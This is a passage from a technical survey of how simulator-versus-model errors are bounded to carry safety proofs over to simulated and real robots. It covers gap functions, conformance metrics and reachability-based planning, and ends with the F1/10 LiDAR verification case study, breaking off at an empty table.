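A single number has to cover the worst error anywhere, even if the model is accurate in most states. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, instead let the bound depend on the state and the command. Their simulation gap function $\gamma$ has one component for each variable $i$, and requires the error in that variable to satisfy $e_i(x,u) \le \gamma_i(x,u)$. They compute it in four steps:

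1. Choose sample states so that every state lies within $r$ of one of them. From each, run the model and the simulator for one step under every command in a finite list.
2. Choose a form for the function, such as a weighted sum of $1$, $x_1$, $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$.
3. Find the weights that make the largest value of this sum at the samples as small as possible, while keeping the sum at least as large as every measured error. The weights enter linearly, so this is a convex program, which standard software can solve.
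4. Add the margin $(L_{\text{error}} + L_{\text{fit}})\,r$. It needs two Lipschitz constants because, between a sample and a new state, the error may rise while the fitted function falls.

Sangeerth and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee with 100% correctness. That is true if the constants are valid upper bounds, but they estimated the constants from data.

Their first example is a motor-driven pendulum, simulated in the physics engine PyBullet with a time step of 0.005 seconds. The controller had to keep the angle between 0 and 0.2 radians and the angular velocity between -0.5 and 0.5 radians per second. They designed controllers with SCOTS, a program that divides the states into cells and searches for commands that keep the system within its limits under every allowed disturbance. A controller designed for the model alone broke the limits in PyBullet, but one designed after they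 added the gap function to the model kept the pendulum within them.

The two runs started from different states, however. With the gap included, SCOTS found a smaller set of states from which it could guarantee staying within the limits. The failing run began outside this smaller set and the successful run inside it. Sangeerth and colleagues explain that starting both runs from a state common to both sets would have hidden the difference. The experiment therefore shows that the first certificate covered too many starting states, but not that the second controller is better from the same start.

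In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, because a badly chosen sum can make the bound much too large. Training penalises outputs below the measured error or above a ceiling $\eta$, and another penalty keeps the network's Lipschitz constant below a chosen limit. They search for the lowest ceiling at which training still succeeds. As before, the bound needs an added margin to cover unsampled states.

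They tested this in the simulator Gazebo on a wheeled robot that can also move sideways. A controller designed without accounting for the gap hit an obstacle, while one that accounted for it reached the target. The ceiling for one position coordinate was 0.11 metres per step, but the margin added another 0.20. About 0.17 of that margin came from the Lipschitz limit of 10 they chose for the network, so most of the margin did not depend on the simulator.

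### When the simulator is noisy

The first gap functions assume that the simulator always gives the same result from the same state and command. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) revisited a 2024 example in which a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, drives around obstacles in Gazebo. They ran the robot 1,000 times from one starting state with a controller designed by the earlier method, and it collided 44 times.

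The new method repeats each sample 1,000 times and compares the average next state with the model's prediction. It then uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, to add an allowance for the difference between this average and the true mean. With the new controller, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision.

The stated guarantee of 95.95% covers only the expected trajectory. The average can be safe even when individual runs are not. If half the runs hit an obstacle on the left and half hit one on the right, the average passes between the obstacles. Sangeerth and colleagues leave guarantees for the actual trajectory to future work. The 1,000 runs without a failure are evidence separate from the guarantee, and they apply to only one starting state.

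The probability also needs further argument, because Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of an inaccurate average at one sampled pair, but the gap function relies on the averages at all sampled pairs. With millions of pairs, some averages could be inaccurate even if each one is unlikely to be.

The amount of sampling is also hard to reconcile with the reported time. Covering the robot's positions and headings at the stated density takes at least 4.9 million states. With 441 commands per state and 1,000 repetitions per command, that comes to about two trillion simulated steps, or nearly 70 million per second over the reported 8.7 hours. The actual sampling was probably sparser, or reused results from one part of the floor for others.

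### Bounds larger than the movement itself

A simple check on any one-step bound is to compare it with how far the model can move in one step.

| System | Bound on the one-step error | Largest movement in one step of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, angle | 0.0048 rad | 0.0025 rad |
| TurtleBot, 2024, position | 0.07 m | 0.01 m |
| Sideways-moving robot, position | 0.31 m | 0.30 m |
| TurtleBot, 2026, position | 0.11 m | 0.01 m |
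| Robotarium, position and heading combined | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In every row the bound is the larger number. A disturbance that large at every step can overpower the controller. The pendulum's angle can fall by at most $0.005 \times 0.5 = 0.0025$ radians per step, while the disturbance can raise it by more than 0.004. Such a disturbance pushes the angle from 0 past 0.2 in under half a second, whatever the motor does.

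Therefore, no controller can keep this uncertain model within its limits, and the worst-case guarantee for the pendulum does not follow from the published numbers. The design may have used different numbers. The printed gap function for the angle matches a coarser grid than the reported one, and the printed gap function for the velocity is negative near an angle of −0.2, which is impossible for a bound on an absolute error. The PyBullet run succeeded, but this does not show that the controller would succeed in other runs.

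Most of the pendulum's bound is margin. At the samples, the fitted function for the angle never exceeded 0.0012 radians, less than half the possible movement. A finer grid would reduce the margin but require more simulation.

### From one step to a whole run

Suppose random sampling from $\pi$ shows that the one-step error exceeds its bound with probability at most 1%. If the steps of a 50-step run were independent draws from $\pi$, up to $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$ of runs would contain an error above the bound. Steps of a real run are not independent, so one can only add the 50 probabilities, which gives an upper limit of 50%. Both figures assume that the state at each step has the distribution $\pi$, which is usually false because a controller tends to steer the system into particular states.

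If the assumption does hold, reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.0002 keeps the total for 50 steps below 1%. This takes about 69,000 samples at the same confidence of $1-10^{-6}$.

Another solution is to treat each run as one sample and record its largest one-step error. An error bound estimated from 1,375 runs is enough to cover 99% of new runs, as long as the new runs use the same controller and draw their starts and disturbances from the same distribution. As with disturbance sets fitted to recorded runs, the guarantee no longer holds if someone later redesigns the controller.

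A valid Lipschitz bound avoids the problem because it holds at every state in the region, and so at every step. In the work of Knuth and colleagues, the guarantee is probabilistic only because the constants might be too small. They need three constants, each valid with probability 97.5%, so all three are valid with probability about 93%, however long the run.

The error bound applies only while the system stays in the sampled region, so Knuth and colleagues require every plan to keep it there. They learned a model of a two-dimensional system from 9,000 samples and used it to plan 70 routes. With feedback control, the true system stayed within 0.199 of its plan on every route, and the guaranteed limit was 0.215. For a planner that used the same kind of model but ignored where the samples were, the largest error on each route averaged 8.7 and reached 15.2. The model was too inaccurate to plan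 with outside the sampled region, and this could not be predicted from its accuracy inside.

### States that the sampling made rare

A failure search looks for the states that random sampling is likely to miss. In the braking example, suppose only one draw in 10,000 from $\pi$ starts with hot brakes. There is then an 87% chance that none of 1,375 samples includes hot brakes. If so, the measured bound is based only on cold brakes, and it still correctly covers more than 99% of $\pi$. A search that controls the starting state or the earlier braking can produce hot brakes in every run.

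The bound and the crash are then both valid results. A single state with a larger error doesn't refute a claim about 99% of $\pi$, and neither would a thousand such states if a search had selected them. Refuting the claim would take fresh random draws from $\pi$. The guarantee also doesn't cover how the system behaves under the search. If the search visits some states up to 100 times as often as they occur under $\pi$, the share of errors above the bound can rise from 1% to 100%.

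Lipschitz bounds do apply to a search, because they cover every state in the region, including rare ones. This makes them easy to test, since a single larger error inside the region proves that the estimated constant was too small or that some assumption of the method failed. One can also include the errors that a search finds when computing either kind of bound, since this can only make the bound larger, but they don't count towards the $N$ random samples.

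The bound can be wrong if the error depends on variables missing from the verified model. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator has the same state variables as the model, but a simulator may also include brake temperature. If every sample starts with cold brakes, the measured error is zero at all speeds and distances, so the estimated Lipschitz constant and the bound are also zero. Hot brakes can still fall short of the modeled deceleration by 2 m/s², and sampling a finer grid of speeds and distances with cold brakes will not detect this.

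Sampling the temperature as well fixes the problem but adds a dimension to the grid. Akella and colleagues partly avoid the problem by sampling the full state of a physical robot before reducing it to position and heading. Their samples include the hidden conditions that occurred during sampling, but no others.

### Contacts

A Lipschitz constant exists only if the error has no jumps. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of physics simulation, notes that contact can make the simulated motion non-smooth. A kink doesn't rule out a Lipschitz constant, since the slope on both sides is finite. Impacts are a bigger problem because velocity changes almost instantly when rigid objects collide, as Parmar, Halm and Posa describe in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (2021).

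Simulators often soften contacts by letting objects sink into each other slightly. In simulations by Parmar and colleagues, a 10-centimetre cube sank 12 millimetres into the floor with a setting comparable to the default in the physics engine MuJoCo. Softer contacts make a Lipschitz constant smaller and easier to estimate, but they make the simulator behave less like a real robot.

Defects in a simulator can produce jumps where the real system has none. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded a simulated robot placing a can in a basket. In one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed went from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it. The physics engine, PhysX, had falsely detected an overlap between the can and the basket wall. At 0.2 m/s the can moves less than a millimetre per step, so two nearly identical states led to speeds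 more than 20 m/s apart. To cover this jump, a Lipschitz constant would have to be above 20,000 m/s per metre, and with samples a centimetre apart the margin would exceed 200 m/s.

Such a bound is useless for a proof, and a grid that missed the defect would give a bound that is too small. It is better to repair the simulator. Zhou and colleagues traced the false contacts to a numerical threshold. With the threshold from a later PhysX version, the number of scripted can placements with false contacts fell from 18 to 1.

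Some simulators are nondeterministic. *PhysLDM* (2026) reports that a simulator running on a graphics processor sometimes gave different results from byte-identical inputs. In those scenes, the runs agreed to within a millimetre until an object hit the ground, after which the runs diverged. No Lipschitz constant can account for different outputs when the distance between the inputs is zero, which is why Knuth and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic systems. Averaging over repeated runs, as in the stochastic gap functions, removes the noise, but a bound on the average still requires it to change smoothly with the state.

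Random sampling does not require smoothness. The walking robot of Akella and colleagues constantly makes and breaks contact with the floor, and their bound applies to it without modification. Sampling can still miss a kind of contact that $\pi$ rarely produces.

If the equations of both models are known, one can calculate the error at a contact instead of sampling it. Li and Chou (2026), in *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes*, plan with a smoothed model in which a robot starts to push an object slightly before touching it. They prove that the exact next state equals the smoothed prediction plus, for each contact, a known correction multiplied by an unknown factor between 1 and 2. Like a gap function, the correction depends on the state and the command, but it comes from the equations, so no states are left unsampled. The proof assumes that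 contacts do not influence one another, though in a numerical test the bound also held when they influenced one another moderately. The method covers only the error from smoothing, so it would not have detected the false contact in PhysX.

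## Bounding the distance between whole trajectories

Large one-step errors can make a proof fail even when complete runs of the model and the simulator stay close together. We can instead bound the distance between the runs. Suppose that, from the same start, the simulator's output never differs from the model's by more than $\varepsilon$. If a proof shows that the model always stays more than $\varepsilon$ away from the unsafe set, the simulator is safe too.

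In the braking example, a car with nominal brakes stops after 40 metres, 5 metres short of the obstacle. Brakes that stay within 0.5 m/s² of nominal add at most 4.4 metres to the stopping distance, so the car still stops before the obstacle. The fading brakes would add 6.7 metres, so the car would hit the obstacle.

This approach doesn't need a disturbance set. Abbas and colleagues point out that industrial design tools rarely support models with free disturbances. Engineers usually build a series of deterministic models instead, each more detailed than the last. No two of these models behave identically, so behaviour inclusion fails, but one can still measure how far apart their trajectories get.

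### Small shifts in time

The largest difference between two trajectories at any instant is a poor measure of the distance between them when the motion includes sudden events. Suppose a puck slides into a wall at 5 m/s and bounces back at the same speed, and the simulator places the wall 5 centimetres further away. The simulated bounce comes 0.01 seconds late. In that interval the two pucks move in opposite directions, so their velocities differ by 10 m/s, although their positions never differ by more than 10 centimetres. A shorter delay would make the velocity difference briefer but no smaller. The textbook *Weak Convergence of Probability Measures* (2020) gives the simplest case, in which two signals that step from 0 to 1 at different times have a maximum difference of 1, however close the times are.

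Hybrid conformance, the measure that Abbas and colleagues use, therefore has one tolerance for time, $\tau$, and another for value, $\varepsilon$. Let $y(t,j)$ be an output at time $t$ after $j$ jumps, where a jump is a sudden event such as a bounce or a gear change. Two recorded outputs $y$ and $y'$ are $(\tau,\varepsilon)$-close up to time $T$ if, for every sample $y(t,j)$ with $t \le T$, there is a sample $y'(s,j)$ such that

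$$|t-s| < \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert y(t,j) - y'(s,j)\rVert < \varepsilon,$$

and the same holds with $y$ and $y'$ exchanged. Two systems conform if their outputs are close for every start and every input. With $\tau$ just above 0.01 seconds, the velocities of the two pucks match exactly and their positions match to within 5 centimetres.

For a fixed unsafe set, the time tolerance adds almost nothing to what must be proved. Every simulator output lies within $\varepsilon$ of a model output at a nearby time, so a margin of $\varepsilon$ is still enough if the proof covers an extra $\tau$ at the end. If the unsafe set moves, the margin must also include the distance it can move in time $\tau$. A pedestrian who walks at 2 m/s covers 0.2 metres in 0.1 seconds, so with $\tau = 0.1$ seconds the model must keep a distance of $\varepsilon + 0.2$ metres.

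Requirements about timing and order need more care. In *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015) stretch and compress the time axis of one run to match it to the other. If no moment shifts by more than $\tau$, a response that comes between $a$ and $b$ seconds after an event in the model comes between $a-2\tau$ and $b+2\tau$ seconds after it in the simulator, because both can shift. This measure preserves the order of events, whereas under hybrid conformance a signal that passes briefly through 1 and then 2 can be $(\tau,\varepsilon)$-close to one that passes through 2 and then 1. Hybrid conformance also ignores discrete actions, as Mohaqeqi and Mousavi (2016) note in *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata*. Two thermostats can conform even if only one of them sends an "off" signal, as long as the temperatures stay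 close.

### Searching for the worst distance

Abbas and colleagues use falsification to search for the worst distance. They run both models side by side and write $(\tau,\varepsilon)$-closeness as a logical formula about the pair of outputs. Their tool, S-TaLiRo, computes a number for how far each pair is from violating the formula and chooses new inputs to reduce it. A negative number means the outputs are not close. Outputs that are close for one $\varepsilon$ are also close for any larger one, so a binary search can look for the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the tool finds no violation.

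They first compared two models of an engine's fuel control, the simpler of which replaces lookup tables with polynomials to make formal analysis possible. With $\tau = 0.01$ seconds, the search found an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.718 over runs of 85 seconds. They then compared a simple model of an automatic transmission with a commercial engine simulator that has 56 state variables, and obtained an $\varepsilon$ of 4.883 with $\tau = 0.0005$ seconds. The second figure is hard to use because the output combines engine speed in revolutions per minute with vehicle speed in miles per hour, and an error of 4.9 hardly matters in the first unit but might in the second.

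A pair of runs that violates the formula proves that the worst distance is at least $\varepsilon$. The safety argument needs an upper bound on that distance, which a finite search can't provide. Abbas and colleagues call their method "best effort", and its chance of missing a violation approaches zero only as the search continues indefinitely.

Another of their experiments shows how often a search can miss a violation. They compared a navigation benchmark with 15 altered versions and required that the original and the altered system never be in different modes for more than half a second. For each version they ran 20 searches of up to 500 tests. For one version, 13 searches found a violation and seven did not, so anyone who had run only one of those seven would have wrongly accepted it. For three versions, no search found a violation, which is good evidence, but not proof, that they conform.

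One can prove that the two systems conform by finding a suitable relation between their states. *Towards composition of conformant systems* (2015) describes one such relation. It must include the paired starting states, and whenever one system moves, the other must have a matching move, at nearly the same time, that leads to another related pair. If the outputs of related states always differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the two systems conform. Deshmukh and colleagues think a similar method has little practical use because it requires the full equations of both systems and is extremely difficult to apply to complex models, so they too search for the worst distance instead. In one of their case studies, two models that differed only in their numerical solver produced trajectories far enough apart to violate a requirement on settling time.

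### How one-step errors accumulate

A one-step error bound can also give a bound on the whole run. Let $g$ be one step of the undisturbed closed loop, so that $x_{k+1} = g(x_k)$, and let $\delta$ be a bound on the size of the residual. Suppose one step of $g$ multiplies the distance between any two states by at most $L$. The distance between the simulator and the model at step $k$ is $e_k = \lVert P(s_k) - x_k\rVert$, and

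$$e_{k+1} \le \lVert g(P(s_k)) - g(x_k)\rVert + \delta \le L\,e_k + \delta.$$

The first term is the old error carried forward and the second is the new error. If both runs start in the same state, repeating this step gives

$$e_k \le \delta\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1}) = \delta\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1} \qquad (L \ne 1).$$

For $\delta = 0.01$, small changes in $L$ have a large effect:

| Steps | $L = 0.95$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.05$ |
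|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 2.09 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 3,458 |

When $L$ is below 1, old errors shrink and the distance never exceeds $\delta/(1-L)$, which is 0.2 here, however long the run. Old errors grow when $L$ is above 1, and the bound soon becomes too large to be useful.

Feedback can change whether $L$ is above or below 1. For example, the plant $x_{k+1} = 1.05\,x_k + u_k$ has $L = 1.05$ in an open-loop comparison, where both systems receive the same recorded commands, and the runs may be 2.09 apart after 50 steps. If each system instead runs the controller $u_k = -0.1\,x_k$ on its own state, $L$ is 0.95 and the distance stays below 0.2. The open-loop comparison would therefore reject a model that is accurate enough for a closed-loop proof.

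The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Let the model be $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + u_k$, and suppose the simulator applies each command one step late. In an open-loop test whose commands change by at most 0.01 per step, the model's and simulator's outputs never differ by more than 0.02. With the controller $u_k = -1.2\,x_k$, each step in the model reverses the state and shrinks it by 30%, so the loop is stable. In the simulator, the late commands cause oscillations that grow by almost 10% per step. The comparison therefore has to include the controller covered by the proof.

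$L$ must hold throughout the region that the runs visit. No finite $L$ holds for the ACAS Xu networks, because their commands jump between fixed values.

### A reduced model with a known error

For linear plants, one can calculate the distance between a detailed and a simplified model. In *Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Control Systems Using Reduced-Order Models*, Han and Krogh (2004) did this for an electronic throttle with seven state variables. Every 20 milliseconds, the controller set one of its commands to 1 or −1, depending on the sign of a measurement. Reachability tools at the time could handle at most six to eight variables, so removing even one or two saved a lot of computation.

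Their method has four steps:

1. Reduce the plant with a standard technique, balanced truncation, which keeps the combinations of variables that most affect the relation between commands and outputs.
2. Connect the full and reduced plants to the same commands and treat the difference between their outputs as the output of one larger linear system.
3. Bound that difference at each time. For a linear system it is the sum of an effect of the starting state and an effect of the commands. Simulating every corner of the starting set bounds the first, and the system's response to a brief pulse, together with the largest possible command, bounds the second.
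4. Compute the reachable set of the reduced model and enlarge it by the bound.

The result covers every run of the full plant, although the simulations are finite in number, because linearity extends them to all starts and commands. Calculating the error for the actual starting set and time span also gave much smaller bounds than the general formula for balanced truncation:

| State variables kept | General formula | Calculated, first output | Calculated, second output |
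|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0069 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.0032 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.048 | 0.0053 |

Han and Krogh used a model with five variables to verify that the throttle came within 5% of its target in 0.2 seconds without overshooting by more than 5%. They rejected a reduced model with four variables because its computed set at the fourth sample contained both positive and negative values of the measurement that controls the switch, so it could switch when the full model did not.

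The error bound assumes that both plants receive the same commands, which is no longer true once the controller switches differently for each. Han and Krogh checked for this by also computing reachable sets for the full model, which is impossible for a large simulator. It is enough to check that the reduced model's enlarged reachable set lies entirely on one side of the switching threshold at each sample. The full model is then on the same side and receives the same next command.

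### Tracking error in trajectory design

Reachability-based trajectory design applies a distance bound while a vehicle is driving. A planner chooses a manoeuvre using a very simple model, and a feedback controller makes the real or simulated vehicle follow it. Engineers calculate in advance how far the vehicle could stray from the plan, and the planner accepts only manoeuvres that would avoid every obstacle even if the vehicle strayed that far.

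Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Trajectory Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in Unforeseen Environments*, introduced the method with a planning model that can change its speed and turning rate instantly. The more detailed model needs time to respond. They bound the difference in velocity by a function of time $g(t)$ and add it to the planning model as a disturbance:

$$\dot x = f_s(t,x,k) + g(t)\,d(t), \qquad |d(t)| \le 1,$$

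where $f_s$ is the planning model and $k$ holds the chosen speed and turning rate. When the plan switches from 1 m/s to a stop, the speed error is 1 m/s at first and then shrinks as the controller brakes. Their bound, $(1-t)^2$ in the first second, adds up to a third of a metre. A constant bound of 1 m/s would add up to a whole metre.

Vaskov, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model*, applied the method to a passenger car in the commercial simulator CarSim, which models the powertrain, chassis and tyres. The planning model has only two state variables, the coordinates of a point on the car's body. Between it and CarSim they put a bicycle model with eight variables, and bounded two errors. They fitted $g$ to lie above the tracking errors of the bicycle model in simulated runs. They also compared the bicycle model with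 CarSim, found position errors of up to 0.12 and 0.15 metres in the two directions, and enlarged the obstacles by those amounts. (By the triangle inequality, distances add when one model stands between two others.)

The car completed ten laps of a track about a kilometre long without crashing, at up to 15 m/s. The track had 20 stationary obstacles, which the car detected only as it approached. It planned a new manoeuvre every half second and could always fall back on braking within the space it had already checked. Under the same time limit, a planner based on random trees crashed once and stopped safely nine times, while a planner based on numerical optimisation never found a route in time. The optimisation planner also completed every lap when allowed an average of 3.7 seconds per plan.

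The safety guarantee depends on error bounds that Vaskov and colleagues found by simulation, so it has the same weakness as the disturbance that Althoff and Dolan fitted to their bicycle model. The bounds cover only speed changes up to 1 m/s and turning rates up to 0.25 radians per second in each plan, and Vaskov and colleagues leave road friction to future work. The printed proof also has a gap, because it differentiates a bound on the accumulated position error to get a bound on the velocity error. This is not valid in general, since a small error can still change quickly. However, the error data they plot are rates of change, and the argument needs a bound on those rates.

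### Probabilistic conformance

If the simulator is random, a few runs may stray much further than the rest. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires only that the distance between two runs be at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-q$. If the model stays more than $\varepsilon$ from the unsafe set with probability $1-r$, then the simulator is safe with probability at least $1-q-r$, where $r$ is zero if the model has a worst-case proof.

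The estimate of $\varepsilon$ comes from simulating $n$ random pairs of runs, sorting their distances from smallest to largest, and taking the one at position $(n+1)(1-q)$, rounded up. With 50 pairs and $q = 0.05$, this is the second largest distance. For a simple noisy car model, that distance was 0.78, and 98.7% of 1,000 new pairs were within it. With 3,000 pairs, the estimate fell to 0.71 and covered 95.2%. Like other bounds from random samples, this one doesn't apply to runs from a failure search.

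Noise can inflate the distance. Two copies of the same simulator with independent noise may produce very different runs and so fail the test, even though they behave identically on average.

Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* by comparing only how often each system meets a requirement. They found that a full and a simplified model of a Toyota powertrain did not conform in their start-up times. For lane keeping, sufficiently large neural networks conformed in settling time to the slower controller they were meant to replace, but a small network might not. Qin and colleagues object that two systems can satisfy a requirement equally often while behaving completely differently. Using the test to transfer a safety proof also requires estimating how often the simulator meets the requirement, and once that is known, the proof about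 the model adds little.

### Compared with one-step bounds

A whole-run bound derived from $e_{k+1} \le L e_k + \delta$ is never tighter than an exact reachability proof that uses $\delta$ directly. Every run of the model with disturbances up to $\delta$ stays within the derived bound of the undisturbed run, so if the undisturbed run is safe with that bound added as a margin, the disturbed model is safe too. The derived bound is still useful when the reachability tool cannot handle the disturbance or over-approximates heavily.

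A bound obtained from complete runs can be much tighter than the one-step bound. If the error alternates between +0.01 and −0.01 and $L$ is 1, the runs never differ by more than 0.01, but the one-step bound allows a difference of 0.5 after 50 steps. The advantage is even larger when an event happens late. To cover the puck's delayed bounce, a disturbance set that is the same at every step would have to allow a velocity error of 10 m/s throughout the run.

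One-step bounds are easier to reuse than distances measured in closed loop, which apply only to the controller tested. Engineers can design a new controller with the gap functions of Sangeerth and Jagtap or those of Sangeerth and colleagues.

The bound $\varepsilon$ covers only the outputs included in the distance, however it is obtained, so a bound on position doesn't limit differences in speed or acceleration. A requirement to stay 2 metres from other cars carries over as a requirement to stay $2-\varepsilon$ metres away. A requirement to reach a target carries over if the model reaches a point at least $\varepsilon$ inside the target's edge. A requirement to stop at an exact point, or never to trigger a particular switch, may not carry over at all.

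A theorem that rules out contact but guarantees no spare distance needs a new proof or a change in its parameters to provide a margin. The highway theorem of Prebet and colleagues holds for any car length, so an engineer can get the margin by entering a greater length. For full braking from 20 m/s with simulation steps of 0.1 seconds, a little over one extra metre would cover the Euler error.

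## When the sensor model is what differs

If a vehicle's controller acts on readings that the verified model's sensor would never produce, the vehicle can crash even though the model allows all of its movements. A replay detects this mismatch only by checking the controller's commands.

A theorem about a sensor-based controller has to specify which readings are possible in each state. It usually does this as for noisy records, with $y_k = h(x_k) + n_k$, where $y_k$ is the reading, $h(x_k)$ is the error-free reading in state $x_k$, and the error $n_k$ is limited to a set $N$. Physics often suggests a bound on how badly a plant can fail (brakes, for example, can at worst do nothing), but a faulty sensor can report any value in its range.

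### Why sensor errors are hard to bound

A LiDAR scanner sends out laser rays in many directions and measures the distance to whatever each ray hits. A shiny surface can deflect a ray so that it never returns, and the scan may then show open space in that direction.

Suppose a small car drives down the middle of a hallway 1.5 metres wide, with a scanner that has a range of 5 metres. The wall beside it is 0.75 metres away, so a missing ray that reads 5 metres is wrong by 4.25 metres. If $N$ allows this error for every ray at once, it also allows a scan that shows no walls, and no controller can steer safely by such a scan. Limiting the number of missing rays helps, but a limit of 5 rays out of 21 still leaves 27,896 possible patterns of missing rays for every scan.

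Sensor errors also persist. The same rays may fail on a metal door in scan after scan until the car has passed it. Suppose the car travels at 2.4 m/s, takes ten scans a second and can turn its wheels by up to 15 degrees. If one bad scan makes it steer fully towards a wall, it moves less than 2 centimetres sideways before the next scan can correct it. If the bad scans continue, it is within 0.3 metres of the wall after just over half a second. A worst-case proof covers both such a sequence and the steady error of a misaligned wheel, but random tests with independent errors hardly ever produce either.

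The error also depends on the scene. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out that camera images may blur at high speed and that LiDAR rays may reflect away at particular angles. The drone in *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) could not always avoid thin obstacles, possibly because some materials reflected too little light back. Even when it faced a plain wall, its scanner returned many zeros. A controller that reads a zero as a distance would detect an obstacle, whereas a missing ray from another scanner would indicate open space, so an error model for one scanner may be wrong for another.

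Verified models rarely include wall material as a variable, just as the braking model omitted brake temperature. Sensor errors measured in one building therefore poorly predict errors in another.

Even a perfect scanner's readings can depend strongly on the car's heading. A ray at angle $\varphi$ from the perpendicular to a wall at distance $d$ reads $d/\cos\varphi$. With the wall 0.75 metres away, the reading is 4.3 metres at 80 degrees and 4.8 metres at 81 degrees. A one-degree uncertainty in heading therefore makes this reading uncertain by about half a metre, but affects the reading of a ray pointing straight at the wall by only about a tenth of a millimetre.

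### The F1/10 proof

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tried to prove that neural networks could use LiDAR to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car through hallways that form a square without hitting a wall. They then tested the same networks on a physical F1/10, the car they had modeled, which is also known as F1TENTH or RoboRacer.

The verified model describes the car with a kinematic bicycle model, which has four variables (two for position, plus speed and heading) and ignores tyre slip. The throttle is constant, so the network controls only the steering, and the car's top speed is about 2.4 m/s. In the LiDAR model, each ray returns the exact distance to the wall it hits, up to 5 metres, so the error set $N$ contains only zero.

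A full scan has 1,081 rays, far too many for the analysis, so the networks received 21, 41 or 61. Ivanov and colleagues trained them with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and a later variant, TD3, which was intended to make training more stable. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons.

The safety requirement was that the car stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take one turn. This had to hold from any starting point in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway. The proof used Verisig, a tool that rewrites the network as a hybrid system (one that mixes continuous change with sudden switches), so a standard reachability program can analyse the network and the car together.

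They divided the starting range into slices half a centimetre wide, and used thinner slices where the analysis was too loose. For the controllers with 21 rays that Verisig could verify, verifying a slice took one to two and a half hours on average. About a tenth of that time was spent on the network and much of the rest on the LiDAR model, because a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls and the tool had to follow each case separately.

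Verisig verified 7 of the 12 controllers with 21 rays. Of the other five, it ran out of time on four and crashed on the last, so it did not show that any of them were unsafe. It also verified 98 of 100 slices for one controller with 41 rays, but could not verify any controller with 61 rays.

### Twenty real runs for each controller

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the car in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. They tested each of the 12 controllers with 21 rays in ten 7-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and in ten more with the hallway unaltered. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is more lenient than the 0.3 metres in the theorem.

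They list the results for each controller separately. Adding up those results gives the following totals:

| Training algorithm | Verified? | Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Yes | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG | No | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3 | Yes | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3 | No | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Both | Yes | 7 | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
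| Both | No | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| All | | 12 | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

In the covered hallway, six of the 70 runs with verified controllers ended in a crash. The theorem would have ruled out these crashes if it had applied there. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to LiDAR faults that they could not eliminate.

They conclude from the covered runs that the LiDAR model is fairly accurate without reflections and that verification is "strongly correlated with safe performance". The small number of crashes supports the claim about the LiDAR model. The claim about verification is harder to defend, because verified controllers were safe in 91% of the covered runs and unverified ones in 90%. The rates may be this close because the unverified controllers are also safe in the model and the tool couldn't prove it.

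In the uncovered hallway, the verified controllers were safe in 67% of runs, compared with 58% for the others. This difference arises only because five of the seven verified controllers were trained with TD3. Among the TD3 controllers, both groups were safe in 90% of runs. The two verified DDPG controllers had zero and two safe runs, much worse than the other DDPG controllers. With so few controllers, these results don't suggest that verification made anything worse, but they give no sign that it helped.

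The difficulty of the proof predicted the results better than its success did. All five verified TD3 controllers passed with slices 0.5 centimetres wide, while the two DDPG controllers needed slices of 0.2 centimetres. Ivanov and colleagues interpret a need for thin slices as a sign that a network may be sensitive to small changes in its input. But in this experiment, slice width varied only with the training algorithm, so either could explain the difference in results.

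*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2026) calls it a "performance flip" when a controller ranks highest in simulation but does worse than others on hardware. Something similar can happen with proofs. Verisig verified two of the three DDPG controllers with 64 neurons per layer and ran out of time on the third, but that controller was safe in eight of its ten uncovered runs.

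### Reproducing the crashes by deleting rays

The scans recorded before crashes in the uncovered hallway had several missing rays. Ivanov and colleagues therefore returned to their simulation and removed five rays at random around the turn, leaving the car model, the walls and the controllers unchanged. They report the results for four controllers:

| Controller | Verified? | Safe simulated runs, five rays missing | Safe real runs, surfaces uncovered |
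|---|---|---|---|
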